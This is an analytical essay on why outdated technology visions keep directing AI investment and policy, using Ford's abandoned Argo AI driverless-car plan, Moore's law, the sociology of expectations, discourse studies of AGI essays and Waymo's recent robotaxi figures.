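# Outdated technology visions that persist in AI strategy and investment plans

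## What an outdated vision is and how to recognise one

Companies, investors and governments commit money to a technology years before anyone can buy it, so they base their plans on what they expect it to become. Sometimes they keep funding it after those expectations prove wrong. In artificial intelligence, the two best-documented cases are the driverless car and the expert system, a program that reaches conclusions by applying the written-out rules of human specialists.

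Ford's driverless car is one example. In August 2016 the company said it would put a car with no steering wheel or pedals on the road within five years (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). Six months later it pledged $1 billion over five years for software to be built by Argo AI, a start-up whose founders had helped lead the self-driving teams at Google and Uber (Ford, 2017). The car did not arrive in 2021. On Ford's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022), the chief executive, Jim Farley, announced that Ford was winding Argo down, and the company took a charge of $2.7 billion.

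A **vision** is a shared picture of what a technology will do, by when and for whom, that a plan relies on. A **premise** is a claim that someone can check and that must hold for the plan to succeed. Premises are often hard to find in the documents that announce a vision. Ford's 2017 release ends with a paragraph of risk factors, including weak demand, vehicle defects, new regulation and cybersecurity, but not the risk that the software might not learn to drive. In 2022, Farley said that driverless cars on a broad scale would need cheap and reliable sensors, algorithms that run on little computing power without draining an electric car, and neural networks that drive more safely than a person in a complicated city. Ford's 2017 plan had needed all three, and the company still had none of them.

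A **roadmap** is a dated sequence of technical and business steps that an organisation commits to. Ford's roadmap included growing Argo to more than 200 people by the end of 2017, putting a car into commercial service in 2021 and, at some later point, selling the software to other firms. Managers can revise a roadmap many times without changing the vision behind it.

An **outdated vision** is one that still directs money or policy even though a premise behind its technical route, product form or payoff has failed. The term doesn't cover a plan that a firm drops as soon as a premise fails, or a failed idea that no longer influences funding or policy.

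### The four parts of a vision

The definition leaves out a vision's date. The reason is easier to see if a vision is divided into four parts: when the technology will arrive, how engineers will build it, what the firm will sell and to whom, and what the firm will earn. This division is an analytical device that none of the carmakers or futures scholars discussed here uses. It is useful because each part can fail while the others hold, and Ford's record contains something close to a separate failure of each.

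Ford's date was 2021. *Look ma, no hands*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that BMW and Volvo had named the same year. A **late vision** is one whose date has passed but whose other premises still hold. Ford's would have been a late vision if the car it described, built as planned, had entered service in 2024 and made money. The plan would then have needed three more years of funding and no other change.

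The technical route was a jump. Engineers grade automation on a scale published by the standards body SAE. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the driver can look away but must take over on request, and at Level 4 the car needs no human backup inside a defined set of conditions. Raj Nair, then Ford's head of product development, told a newspaper in 2016 that the company would take a "full leap" to full autonomy. It also bought into the hardware, with a $75 million investment in Velodyne, a maker of laser range sensors, as Korosec (2016), in *Ford Is Planning To Mass Produce Self-Driving Taxis By 2021*, recorded. By October 2022 the order of march had reversed. Ford moved several hundred Argo employees onto a Level 3 version of BlueCruise, its driver-assistance system, and Farley said the skills they built there would be essential to driverless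 cars later. The destination had survived and the way to it had changed. (This is evidence of what Ford's managers had come to believe. It does not prove that nobody could make the leap.)

Ford planned a purpose-built vehicle for ride-hailing fleets, with sales to ordinary drivers to follow. In April 2019 Jim Hackett, then Ford's chief executive, said the first car was still coming in 2021, but "its applications will be narrow, what we call geo-fenced", according to IndustryWeek. This meant that it would work only inside a mapped area. Level 4 always implies limits, so the change broke no technical promise, but it was a large commercial retreat. Ford later said that in 2017 it had expected to bring Level 4 "broadly to market by 2021", according to Just Auto, and a service confined to a few districts has far fewer customers than a broad one.

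The payoff can also fail, even if the engineering succeeds completely, because a taxi without a driver may still cost more to run than a taxi with one. Mark Fields, the chief executive who made the Argo deal, expected it to create value for shareholders and technology that Ford could license. Five years later, Farley put the industry's investment in Level 4 at more than $100 billion and said that "no one has defined a profitable business model at scale". DBusiness' *Ford Posts Q3 Loss, Refocuses Capital Spending for Advanced Driving Systems* reported that Argo had also failed to attract new investors.

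Farley's statement that nobody had found a profitable model by 2022 is much weaker than showing that none exists, and a believer could fairly reply that profits were late too. Anyone can defend an undated claim by asking for more time. In Ford's case, a narrower claim settles the matter. John Lawler, the finance chief, said on the same call that Level 2 and Level 3 systems had more potential customers and would reach scale sooner and more profitably. Ford's plan had depended on Level 4 being a good use of its money compared with the alternatives, and by 2022 its own managers no longer thought it was. That premise had failed, whether or not driverless taxis eventually succeed.

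### Used futures and official futures

Futures researchers noticed the general pattern before the driverless car became such a clear case of it. The political scientist Sohail Inayatullah named it the "used future", meaning a future taken second-hand from someone else. The term is one of six foundational concepts in *Six pillars* (Inayatullah, 2008). The example was Asian cities, which were copying a Western model of development while cities elsewhere were discarding it.

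The term later came to refer to habits rather than images. In *Ensuring culture does not eat strategy (and scenarios) for breakfast*, Inayatullah (2015) defined used futures as practices that organisations continue although they do not match the future those organisations want. *To see your future examine what you're doing now*, an article for Melbourne Business School, describes a health insurer from Inayatullah's consulting work. The insurer compared its practices with changes in diet, ageing and genomics, and concluded that insuring people and waiting for them to fall ill was no longer its best long-term strategy. It began to see itself as a guide that helps customers stay well. Inayatullah gives no figures on how the insurer fared, so the case illustrates the concept but does not test it.

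Unlike a used future, an outdated vision has to contain a claim that has turned out false. Inayatullah asks whether a practice fits what the organisation wants, so the insurer's old business could have been a used future even if it had passed every factual check, with premiums and payouts matching the forecasts.

Popular use of the term has drifted further, towards treating any old idea as outdated. IDEO's *The "used future" trap* (2025), by the designer Jennifer Lo, takes the humanoid housekeeping robot as its main example and calls it a dream of the 1960s. The dream is that old, but age alone does not make it outdated. Lo names no premise that has failed. She objects that the image is nostalgic and distracts designers from rethinking how households work. The same article praises a 2015 IDEO project that imagined shared, adaptive vehicles, and describes them as strongly similar to the driverless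 carriages now appearing around San Francisco. By that account, a vision can still hold up after ten years.

A related term in corporate foresight, which prepares firms for several possible futures, is the "official future". *Killing the Official Future*, an article first published in Research-Technology Management, describes it as the assumptions about the future that people in an organisation share, together with their understanding of how the organisation has coped with those assumptions before. This shared model lets a manager react at once when a competitor cuts prices or a storm threatens a delivery, but it changes slowly, and people tend to interpret contrary evidence to fit it. Since nobody writes the model down, the recommended way to find it is to interview managers and front-line staff. Typically, six to ten trends come up in at least half the interviews and another twenty or thirty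 come up more than once. A report of these trends shows the organisation what it has been assuming.

The article relies mostly on anecdotal evidence from a book on who survives shipwrecks and climbing accidents and a 1983 Royal Dutch Shell study of what long-lived companies have in common. We can learn little from the traits survivors share without knowing how many failed companies also had them. The article's worked example also shows, probably unintentionally, that a firm replacing one official future with another needs to check the new one just as carefully. It criticises a former head of General Motors for doubting that Apple could make cars, and attributes the doubt to an official future in which people drive themselves. The article instead proposes a future of shared, self-driving electric cars that would need "far less complexity in construction". Ford adopted much the same vision,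 and by 2022 Farley was describing broad Level 4 deployment as "perhaps the toughest technical problem of our time".

### What an outdated vision is not

The most common mistake is to confuse an outdated vision with a forecast that was merely wrong. An analyst who said in 2016 that driverless cars would be everywhere by 2021, but had no budget to spend on the idea, made an error that had little effect. Less obviously, a vision can be outdated even if its forecast comes true, as it would be if a driverless fleet launched on the promised day and then lost money on every trip.

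Late visions are harder to tell from outdated ones, because both have missed a date and that is usually what people notice first. A late vision needs a new schedule and cost estimate, after which it may still be worth funding, while an outdated one needs a different route or product, or should be stopped. Managers who mistake an outdated vision for a late one will keep moving the date, and each new date will look reasonable.

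A sunk cost is money that an organisation has spent and cannot recover. Ford's $2.7 billion charge illustrates this. It was a non-cash entry that recorded a loss of value in a stake Ford already held, and neither closing Argo nor keeping it open would have undone the earlier payments. Economists advise ignoring sunk costs when choosing what to do next. Sound projects have them as well as bad ones, so their size doesn't show whether a vision is outdated. But people find them hard to ignore, which is one source of escalation of commitment, the habit of putting more into a course of action after evidence that it is failing.

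Path dependence means that earlier choices narrow later ones. In 2020 Ford and Volkswagen completed a deal that made them equal owners of most of the driverless-car developer Argo. Two years later Ford decided to leave and Volkswagen followed. People familiar with the matter told Fortune (2022) that Ford's decision led to Volkswagen's. Volkswagen may not have changed its mind about driverless cars, but its options were worse without its partner. A firm can also stay with an inferior technology because switching would cost more than it would gain. If its managers have worked this out, they hold no false belief, and showing them that the technology is inferior will not change their decision.

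### Three questions

These distinctions reduce to a short test: which premise failed, when was that knowable, and what spending still depends on it?

The first question is which specific claim in the vision has turned out to be wrong. "Driverless cars were overhyped" is too vague an answer, because nobody could say what would count against it. "Level 4 automation is a better use of Ford's capital than Level 3" is specific enough. If the predicted date is the only error anyone can name, the vision is late rather than outdated.

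The second question guards against hindsight, and in Ford's case the answer depends heavily on the first. Meyer (2017) reported in *Ford CEO Hackett Sets Aside 2021 Autonomous Vehicle Deadline* that Hackett was already reviewing the 2021 plan in August 2017, half a year after the Argo pledge. In April 2019 Hackett told an audience in Detroit that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". But these early doubts concerned the date and breadth of the service. The evidence at the time still supported the payoff, since a rival carmaker took an equal stake in Argo in 2020. The failed search for new investors came some time before the write-down of October 2022. So if the premise that failed was the payoff, Ford probably held an outdated vision for a couple of years at most. Counting from Hackett's first review would make it five years, and would blame Ford's managers for ignoring evidence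 they did not yet have.

For the third question, only money that an organisation could still withhold or redirect counts, which excludes the $2.7 billion. Headline figures are misleading here too. In March 2019, according to Motor Authority, Ford named Michigan as the place where it would make driverless cars and promised to spend $900 million on a plant. Only the spending that would have been useless without driverless cars depended on the vision, and that share is much smaller if the plant can also build ordinary cars. In October 2022 Ford moved its capital from Argo's work to driver assistance. Farley told investors that the company still believed in Level 4, but a vision costs very little once a company stops funding it.

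## How a forecast becomes part of a plan

Ford's 2021 car began as a forecast, which within six months had led to a budget, a start-up and a hiring target. Sociologists of technology have studied this kind of change since the early 1990s, in a field called the sociology of expectations. They examine how forecasts about a new technology change what people do now, whether or not the forecasts come true. Scholars in the Expectations Network, which began in 2002, hold that expectations play a decisive part in whether a technology succeeds, and that early hopes for a new field often turn out to be far too high.

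### From promise to requirement

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements, so that a claim that a technology could one day do something useful becomes something engineers have to deliver. Van Lente traced this change at three scales. In a research project at the chemical company Akzo, expectations shaped the project's agenda and protected it from cuts. In membrane technology, which uses thin filters to separate liquids or gases, a community formed around a technology that was still largely a possibility. The third case was the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

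Competition was a major reason organisations joined the membrane field. Engineers kept asking what Shell was planning, what Japan was funding and how far firms in California had got. Each organisation that joined for fear of being left behind gave the next one a reason to join. One interviewee even reasoned that the field must matter because university sociologists were writing its history.

Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe the process as a cycle. It starts with a vague picture of a possible world. People who want that world list the specific functions the technology would need, then use the list to justify funding and a project with some protection. The work leads to a revised promise, and the cycle starts again. After several rounds the gap between the promise and the actual technology may shrink, though Borup and Konrad warn that it doesn't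 always. They contrast this with consumer products, which usually come close to what the seller promised. Someone who buys a kettle learns within minutes whether it works, while the backer of a research programme may wait ten years.

Ford promised a car without a steering wheel. Nobody can take over driving in such a car, so the promise became a requirement that Argo's software reach Level 4. Once Ford had funded the work, an engineer could ask whether the software was getting closer to Level 4, and a manager could ask whether hiring was on schedule, without either asking whether Level 4 was the best use of Ford's money.

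Firms have good reason to exempt young projects from normal tests of financial return, because a technology that is years from sale would fail them. But a project that doesn't have to show a return produces little evidence when the assumption behind its payoff turns out to be wrong. Promises also tend to lose their hedges when they become requirements. "We think we could do this by 2021" becomes a line in a schedule, and the people who inherit the schedule may never have heard the "we think". Managers can still reopen a requirement, as Hackett did when he reviewed Ford's plan in 2017, but someone has to choose to do so, and by then other people's jobs depend on the decision.

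A broad vision can also survive when projects based on it fail. Borup and Konrad suggest that some fields, such as information technology, have a hierarchy of expectations, with a few general visions that nearly everyone shares and many narrower ones held by particular groups. When a project fails, its backers can give up the narrow vision and keep the general one, as Ford did when it closed Argo.

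Expectations can also help to bring about what people expect. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) set out the field's ideas in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. According to Barkett's (2026) summary of their view in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, promising a technology helps to create the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. For example, a carmaker that announces a driverless car can recruit engineers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and their work makes the car more likely.

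### Moore's law

Moore's law is the best-known case of a forecast that people worked to fulfil. In 1965 Gordon Moore, the research manager of Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he lengthened the interval to two years. The chip industry kept roughly to that pace for decades.

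Disco and van der Meulen (2009) argue that chip-making techniques cannot explain why Moore's law held so well. People in industry, science and government judged their own and each other's work by the values it predicted, and worked to reach them. Hronszky (2013) calls the law a deliberate self-fulfilling prophecy in *A prekompetitív innováció iparági szintű megszervezhetőségéről a Moore törvény története alapján*, a Hungarian-language history of it. The law allowed an entire industry to organise precompetitive research, which rival firms share before they compete on products.

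Sharing the forecast mattered because no firm can make a new generation of chips alone. The chip-maker needs new optical equipment, chemicals and design software from different suppliers, and each supplier's product is useless if the others are late. With a common forecast, they all knew what to have ready and when. From the 1990s the industry wrote the forecast down, first in an American roadmap and then in an international one that ran until 2016. Its tables listed, year by year, the dimensions and other values that future chips would need, with red marking the values that nobody yet knew how to manufacture. Ford's 2017 release gave no such warning about software, which was missing from its list of risks.

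The forecast was also easy to check, because engineers could count the components on a chip and the next target was never more than a few years away. If the industry fell behind, everyone would find out within one generation of chips and could adjust, as Moore did in 1975 by changing only the interval. Ford's announced roadmap was harder to check, since Argo could meet its hiring target whether or not its cars were getting better at driving.

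Hronszky also describes Moore's law as the recognition and use of the technical and economic opportunities that miniaturisation offered. For a long time, smaller components were cheaper and faster, so sales of each generation of chips helped pay for the next. Frequent checks could not have kept the doubling going without these benefits. The checks gave firms a reason to keep investing by showing every few years that the forecast still held.

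### Driverless cars in law and public budgets

Public authorities began making policy for driverless cars while companies were still promising them. In *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues mapped the laws and governors' orders on automated vehicles that American states had adopted by July 2022. All but seven states had at least one. The researchers sorted these measures into six topics: task forces, insurance and liability, funding, commercial use, testing, and platoons of connected trucks.

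The first step is often a task force, which a governor or legislature convenes to help bring automated vehicles to the state and to recommend rules for them. This commits the state to very little, but a group with that brief is unlikely to recommend waiting. Agrawal and colleagues treat task forces as an early sign of firmer legislation. Michigan's legislature, for example, asked for recommendations in 2013 and passed a much fuller set of laws three years later. The sequence resembles the cycle that Borup and Konrad describe, in which a general hope leads to a list of needs and then to a commitment.

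Laws on testing driverless cars are a weaker example of planning around a forecast. Nineteen states had such laws by July 2022, and the laws deal mostly with cars that already exist. When Google tested in Nevada in 2012, the state required two people in the car, one ready to take the wheel and the other watching the computer. Such a rule makes sense even if driverless cars never go on sale, so the state loses almost nothing if the forecast is wrong.

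Funding is a firmer commitment, and only four states had passed funding laws. In 2016 Pennsylvania allowed up to $40 million for intelligent transportation systems and automated vehicle technology. Only part of that sum depended on the forecast, because intelligent transportation includes things like traffic monitoring, which is useful to human drivers. In the researchers' table, the state's law on a task force dates from 2018, two years after the funding.

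Agrawal and colleagues do not show that a forecast caused any of these laws. States may have passed them to attract companies that were testing cars, or copied them from their neighbours. The review does show how a forecast can seem better supported than it is. The researchers found 100 articles that gave dates for automated passenger cars, and most had taken their dates from other sources. An official who read a dozen of them might believe that a dozen teams had independently reached the same conclusion. That mistake would be expensive in plans for special lanes, 5G networks or driver retraining, which the researchers say depend on timing.

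In its November 2017 Budget, the British government adopted a date that Ford, BMW and Volvo had named, saying it wanted fully self-driving cars on the roads by 2021. The cars did not arrive by then. In 2024 Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act, which creates a system for authorising such cars, and ministers then spoke of 2026. The government could not meet the 2021 target by itself, and replaced it with a legal framework that was within its power.

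### Visions that a whole society shares

Some visions spread well beyond the organisations that fund them. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim call these **sociotechnical imaginaries**, meaning widely shared pictures of a desirable future achieved through science and technology, which institutions sustain and leaders act out in public. Their examples are national, such as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme to promote nuclear power and South Korea's plans to develop the country around nuclear energy. Unlike a forecast, an imaginary includes a view of how people ought to live. Once enough institutions have adopted it, people stop noticing its assumptions and find other futures hard to picture.

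Stephen Hilgartner's term **vanguard vision** applies at an earlier stage. It describes a future put forward by the people closest to a technology, who claim the authority to say what is possible and desirable. Ford's driverless car in 2016 was one example. Neither an imaginary nor a vanguard vision has to contain a checkable claim, so applying either term to a plan doesn't show that the plan has become outdated.

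### Two studies of statements about general intelligence

Two recent papers apply these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that could do any intellectual task a person can. Barkett compared two essays, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024, about 1,000 words) and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024, about 10,000 words). Barkett used close reading and critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how an author's wording and omissions relate to the author's position. Both texts are public essays by chief executives, Altman of OpenAI and Amodei of Anthropic, so differences of genre can't explain what the comparison finds.

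Barkett identifies four moves that the two essays share. The first, self-exemption, is to present oneself as a sober observer and then make sweeping predictions. Amodei, for instance, criticises leaders who talk like prophets, then forecasts a doubled human lifespan. The second, teleological naturalisation, is to treat AGI as the next stage of history. Altman moves from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age" and reduces decades of disputed research to the words "deep learning worked". The third, qualified acknowledgement, is to admit a risk and quickly set it aside. Altman does this with lost jobs by pointing out that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. The fourth is implicit indispensability. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, yet each describes a future that readers can hardly imagine without companies like the author's.

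Barkett concludes that the pattern comes at least partly from the two companies' position, since rivals with different cultures had reasons to sound different. Two essays published within weeks of each other are weak evidence for this. Barkett accepts that imitation or shared market pressure may explain some of the likeness, and that the analysis cannot show whether any reader was persuaded. The analysis also covers only what the essays promise, and does not trace whether either one influenced a budget or a law.

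The self-exemption finding can also be disputed. Barkett treats a caveat as genuine if it narrows the claims that follow it. Amodei names five things that limit what intelligence can speed up, including the pace of the physical world and the need for data, and estimates that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. Barkett calls the list "a real analytical effort" but counts it as rhetoric because the numbers rest on guesses. Another reader could fairly say that Amodei made a bold forecast and gave its limits.

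*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) draws on a wider set of material, including blog posts, interviews and company documents. It distinguishes ordinary hype, which surrounds a product or breakthrough and soon fades, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time. Nobody can check that promise now, so investment continues. The paper describes nine areas of uncertainty. Four concern the technology: what AGI means, what it would be used for, when it would arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that this vagueness lets companies and investors change their promises without visibly breaking their word, and helps them present the future as unavoidable and regulation as pointless.

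OpenAI's April 2025 funding round fits this account, since it raised up to $40 billion with AGI research as a stated purpose. But OpenAI also had a popular product to sell by then, so the round fits other accounts too. Belsunces Gonçalves gives no rule for choosing the statements, so it is hard to know how many others would have contradicted the theory. Some statements in the paper are also more specific than the theory implies. Amodei said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though perhaps much later, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as a system that earns at least $100 billion in profits, which is a strange definition of intelligence but one that can be checked.

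The paper's larger problem is that it assumes AGI is not technically feasible and calls it a fiction partly for that reason. Investors and governments most need to know whether AGI is feasible, and an analysis of how people talk about AGI cannot settle that.

### Influential visions can be correct

Barkett says the point of the analysis is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong. A vision can attract money, shape laws and leave little room for alternatives, and still turn out to be right. Moore's law did all of this, and for decades chips matched its prediction. Disco and van der Meulen remark that people spoke of it as if it were a law of nature, which is very close to what Barkett calls teleological naturalisation. So a planner can infer very little about whether a technology will work from claims that it is inevitable.

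A stronger version of the objection is that difficult technologies succeed partly because people are confident in them. On this view, driverless cars were late because investors lost their nerve, and critics who called them overhyped helped cause the failure they predicted. This could be true in a particular case, but the same defence could be made for every failed vision, so there needs to be a limit on when it applies.

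Belief affects some of a plan's assumptions more than others. Shared confidence can attract engineers, test cars and computing power, which may solve a technical problem sooner. It has much less effect on what passengers will pay for a ride, or on whether another product would earn more from the same investment. Ford's plan failed on that last assumption, and more confidence in Argo would probably not have changed that.

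## Driverless cars: what was promised and what arrived

Between 2012 and 2022 about twenty companies, Ford among them, put a year on the driverless car. They were not all describing the same car, and some of their forecasts look much better or worse depending on which car the speaker had in mind. The usual vocabulary is the scale on which Ford retreated from Level 4 to Level 3. In full, as SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets it out, the scale has six levels:

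- Level 0: a person does all the driving.
- Level 1: the car either steers or controls its speed, and the driver does the rest.
- Level 2: the car does both while the driver watches the road.
- Level 3: the driver can look away until the car asks for help.
- Level 4: the car needs no human backup within set conditions.
- Level 5: the car drives itself anywhere that a person reasonably could.

Blind-spot warnings and emergency braking leave a car at Level 0, since neither takes over the driving for more than a moment. The levels describe who is driving, not how much ground the car can cover, so a shuttle on one street and a taxi service across a large city can both be Level 4. Agrawal and colleagues cite research suggesting that the numbering leads people to expect steady progress from one level to the next. But Waymo, the Google offshoot that runs the largest American robotaxi service (taxis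 with no driver inside), never sold a car at Level 2 or 3.

### Automated highways

Inventors were demonstrating driverless cars by 1925, and the idea reached a mass audience at the 1939 World's Fair in New York. General Motors' Futurama exhibit there showed a country of broad highways on which cars drove themselves. According to Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*, cited by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2022) in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, GM later promised such cars by 1960, repeated the promise at the 1964 World's Fair, and in 2010 joined the Chinese carmaker SAIC in promising them by 2030. Jameson Wetmore, who studies technology, has remarked that at every point in the past fifty years someone was saying driverless cars were twenty years away.

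From the 1960s to the 1990s, American researchers worked on a version of the driverless car that put much of the equipment in the road. The car would drive itself only on specially built highways, which makes it Level 4 in today's terms. In 1981 General Motors engineers described such a system in a report for the Federal Highway Administration, with cars following each other at intervals of half a second to two seconds. Shortening the interval from two seconds to half a second would in theory have raised a lane's maximum capacity from 1,800 to 7,200 cars an hour without widening the road.

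Agrawal and colleagues found six sets of forecast dates for automated highways, published between 1967 and 1997. The more optimistic ones put working technology within ten years but its sale to the public 24 to 35 years away. That gap almost vanished in later forecasts for cars that need no special road. The median time from forecast to predicted date was 5.5 years for working technology and 6 years for a car or service the public could use. The comparison is rough because only two of the highway studies gave an early date for sale, but the difference makes sense. A highway has to be rebuilt before anyone can use it for automated driving, while driverless cars seemed to need only software and sensors.

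Brooks (2025) blames excitement about full self-driving for ending work on a better idea, smart roads, including projects like the National Automated Highway System Consortium of the 1990s. If governments and companies had kept working on smart roads, he argues, cars would now drive themselves on freeways using roadside sensors shared by every car, at a fraction of what Waymo's equipment costs per car. The dates don't fit this explanation very well. The federal transport department had already turned from automated highways to intelligent vehicles by 1997, seven years before DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the first of the three driverless-vehicle contests that set off the modern boom. Excitement about driverless cars may explain why nobody revived smart roads, but it can't explain why the department moved away from them. One obvious difficulty with smart roads is that an equipped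 highway is useless until many people own cars that can use it, and nobody wants to buy such a car until the highway exists.

### What researchers and companies forecast

To collect the modern forecasts, Agrawal and colleagues searched three databases of journal articles and one of transport reports, and found 2,421 records. They removed duplicates and papers on topics such as underwater vehicles or narrow engineering problems. They read 633 in full, traced repeated dates back to their origins, and ended up with 67 timelines from 43 sources. Six of these were for automated highways. Of the other 61, eight gave a year when the technology would work, 27 gave a year when the public could buy or use it, and 26 gave a future market share.

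There were too many company announcements to search systematically, so they looked for press releases and news stories from 2010 to September 2022 about the major developers operating in the United States. They warn that this sample may be biased. It probably favours bold dates, which newspapers are keener to print than cautious ones.

By September 2022, none of the predicted dates for mass deployment had been met. Companies had predicted shorter timelines than researchers, with a median of 4.5 years for cars sold to private buyers (20 forecasts) and 3.5 years for ride-hailing, taxi and delivery services (10 forecasts), compared with about 6 years in the literature. For company forecasts of only when the technology would be ready, the median was 1.5 years, though four of those six forecasts were Tesla's.

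Agrawal and colleagues suggest that companies' forecasts differed from outsiders' because companies had money at stake, while outsiders lacked current data and reasoned from the spread of earlier products such as smartphones. Part of the difference may arise because the literature covers both Level 4 and Level 5, while few of the company forecasts mention Level 5. The median forecast in the literature was 5 years to a Level 4 car or service and 13 years to a Level 5 one. Both groups were badly wrong, but if the fair comparison is with Level 4, the carmakers' 4.5 years was barely more optimistic than the researchers' 5, which is based on only seven published forecasts.

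The companies' own list is long enough to show how their claims varied. These are ten of the 36 forecasts on it:

| Company | Made in | Date named | What it forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2012 | Before 2017 | Self-driving cars on the market | Missed |
| Google | 2014 | 2019 | Self-driving cars everywhere | Missed |
| Ford | 2015 | 2020 | Self-driving cars in defined areas, not necessarily Ford's | Arguably met by Waymo in October 2020 |
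| BMW | 2016 | 2021 | Production of cars at Levels 3 to 5 | Missed |
| Nissan | 2016 | 2020 | Self-driving cars for city conditions | Missed |
| Volvo | 2017 | 2021 | Self-driving cars for highways | Missed |
| Cruise | 2017 | 2019 | Commercial launch "at scale" in cities | Missed |
| Ford and Argo AI | 2017 | 2021 | Level 4 cars in production for ride-hailing | Missed; Ford closed Argo |
| Honda | 2017 | 2020 | Mass production of Level 3 cars | Small release in March 2021 |
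| General Motors | 2021 | 2030 | Self-driving cars on sale to private buyers | Not yet due |

Agrawal and colleagues mark 23 of the 36 forecasts as missed, including two for 2022, which still had three months left. Of the other 13, twelve named 2022 or a later year, and one, from Renault-Nissan, was not marked as missed although its date had passed. This does not vindicate the forecasters, but the claim that "none came true" includes forecasts whose dates had not yet arrived, which made up a third of the list.

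Honda came closest of the carmakers to meeting its own forecast. In March 2021, a few months after its 2020 target, it began leasing a Level 3 version of its Legend saloon in Japan. The car could drive itself in slow motorway traffic while the driver looked away. Honda made only 100 of them, far short of the mass production it had forecast.

Ford's 2015 forecast is harder to judge. Mark Fields, then chief executive, expected someone to have self-driving cars working in defined areas by 2020. Agrawal and colleagues count this as a miss, but they also cite Waymo's October 2020 announcement that it was opening a fully driverless service to the general public in Phoenix. The service covered only part of the metropolitan area and gave few rides, but Fields had forecast only defined areas. His was the most modest of the forecasts and the closest to being right, but Ford then bet on something more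 ambitious.

Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless car project, became more modest in his forecasts. In 2014 he predicted that self-driving cars would be so common by 2019 that his son, who would reach driving age that year, would never need a licence. By 2019 he was running another developer, Aurora, and talked of hundreds or perhaps thousands of cars on the road by 2024. That was about right, since Waymo alone had 1,500 by May 2025.

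The date General Motors forecast is still more than three years away, but the company has already closed Cruise, the subsidiary whose technology it planned to build the car on.

Most forecasts of market share have also not reached their target dates, but they look less accurate than the forecasts of launch dates. Most forecasts of driverless cars' share of all vehicles were 10 to 25 per cent by 2030 and more than half by 2050. One 2017 study forecast that Level 5 cars would account for 95 per cent of use by 2031. Ten per cent of the roughly 260 million cars in the United States would be 26 million, and Waymo has about 4,000.

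### What arrived

Waymo began inside Google in January 2009 and gave its first ride with nobody at the wheel in Austin in 2015. At the end of 2025 it served five American cities. Waymo (2026) reports that it gave 15 million rides that year, more than three times as many as in 2024. In September 2026 it began letting in customers who had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the new total at 14 cities. Since 14 October, anyone with the app has been able to hail a car in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). At the end of October, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) counted 15 cities, with another 15 listed as next. The count depends partly on whether San José is counted separately from San Francisco.

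The company does not publish the size of its fleet in each city. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, cites a Bloomberg breakdown totaling at least 3,800 cars at the start of September, including more than 1,200 around San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. The investment-research firm Sacra puts the fleet at about 4,000 cars in early November, giving more than 500,000 rides a week.

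Herger estimates about 4 million rides a month, far more than the roughly 2.2 million that Sacra's figure implies. Herger starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco area and scales up by the number of cars. Official filings rule out that starting figure. Companies that carry passengers in driverless cars in California must report their trips to the state's utilities commission, and Waymo had only about 1.3 million rides a month in the whole state in July and August.

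Those filings are the best public evidence of how the service is doing. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 rides in September 2026, the most in any month and 50 per cent more than a year earlier. That is about 357,000 a week, or roughly 70 per cent of Sacra's national figure. Most of Waymo's rides are still in California, although nearly half its cars are elsewhere.

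September was a good month, but Waymo's California rides from July to September came to 4.08 million, 3 per cent fewer than in the previous three months. Waymo had stopped using freeways in May after several safety incidents, and gradually returned to them from the end of July. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state, 18 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Most of the extra miles were driven without a rider, and the share of such miles rose from 41.1 to 47.9 per cent. The filings don't show why, but Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been moving into position for new areas, or that the freeway pause may have left them badly spread out.

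The safety figures improved in the same quarter. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California, down from 291, or 6.0 per million miles. The state counts any contact, however slight, so this rate can't be compared with police figures for human drivers. Waymo says its record is statistically better than that of human drivers, citing 127 million driverless miles. The total had passed 300 million by late October, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026). Americans drive almost 9 billion miles a day, so Waymo's total equals about 48 minutes of the country's driving.

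### Whether the cars are driverless

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) disputes that Waymo delivered what the industry promised. He says that in 2017 a self-driving car meant one that drove itself with no human input, and he lists the people who now help run Waymo's service. Riders can call customer agents from inside the car. Remote staff can look through the cameras and tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, or to turn left instead of right. Gig workers take small jobs through an app called Honk, such as shutting a door a passenger left open.

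Waymo's reliance on remote staff became visible on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and cars waiting for an answer blocked junctions. A remote team large enough for a normal day can be far too small when many cars need help at once. Waymo suspended the service and said it would change the software so that its cars acted more decisively in a power cut.

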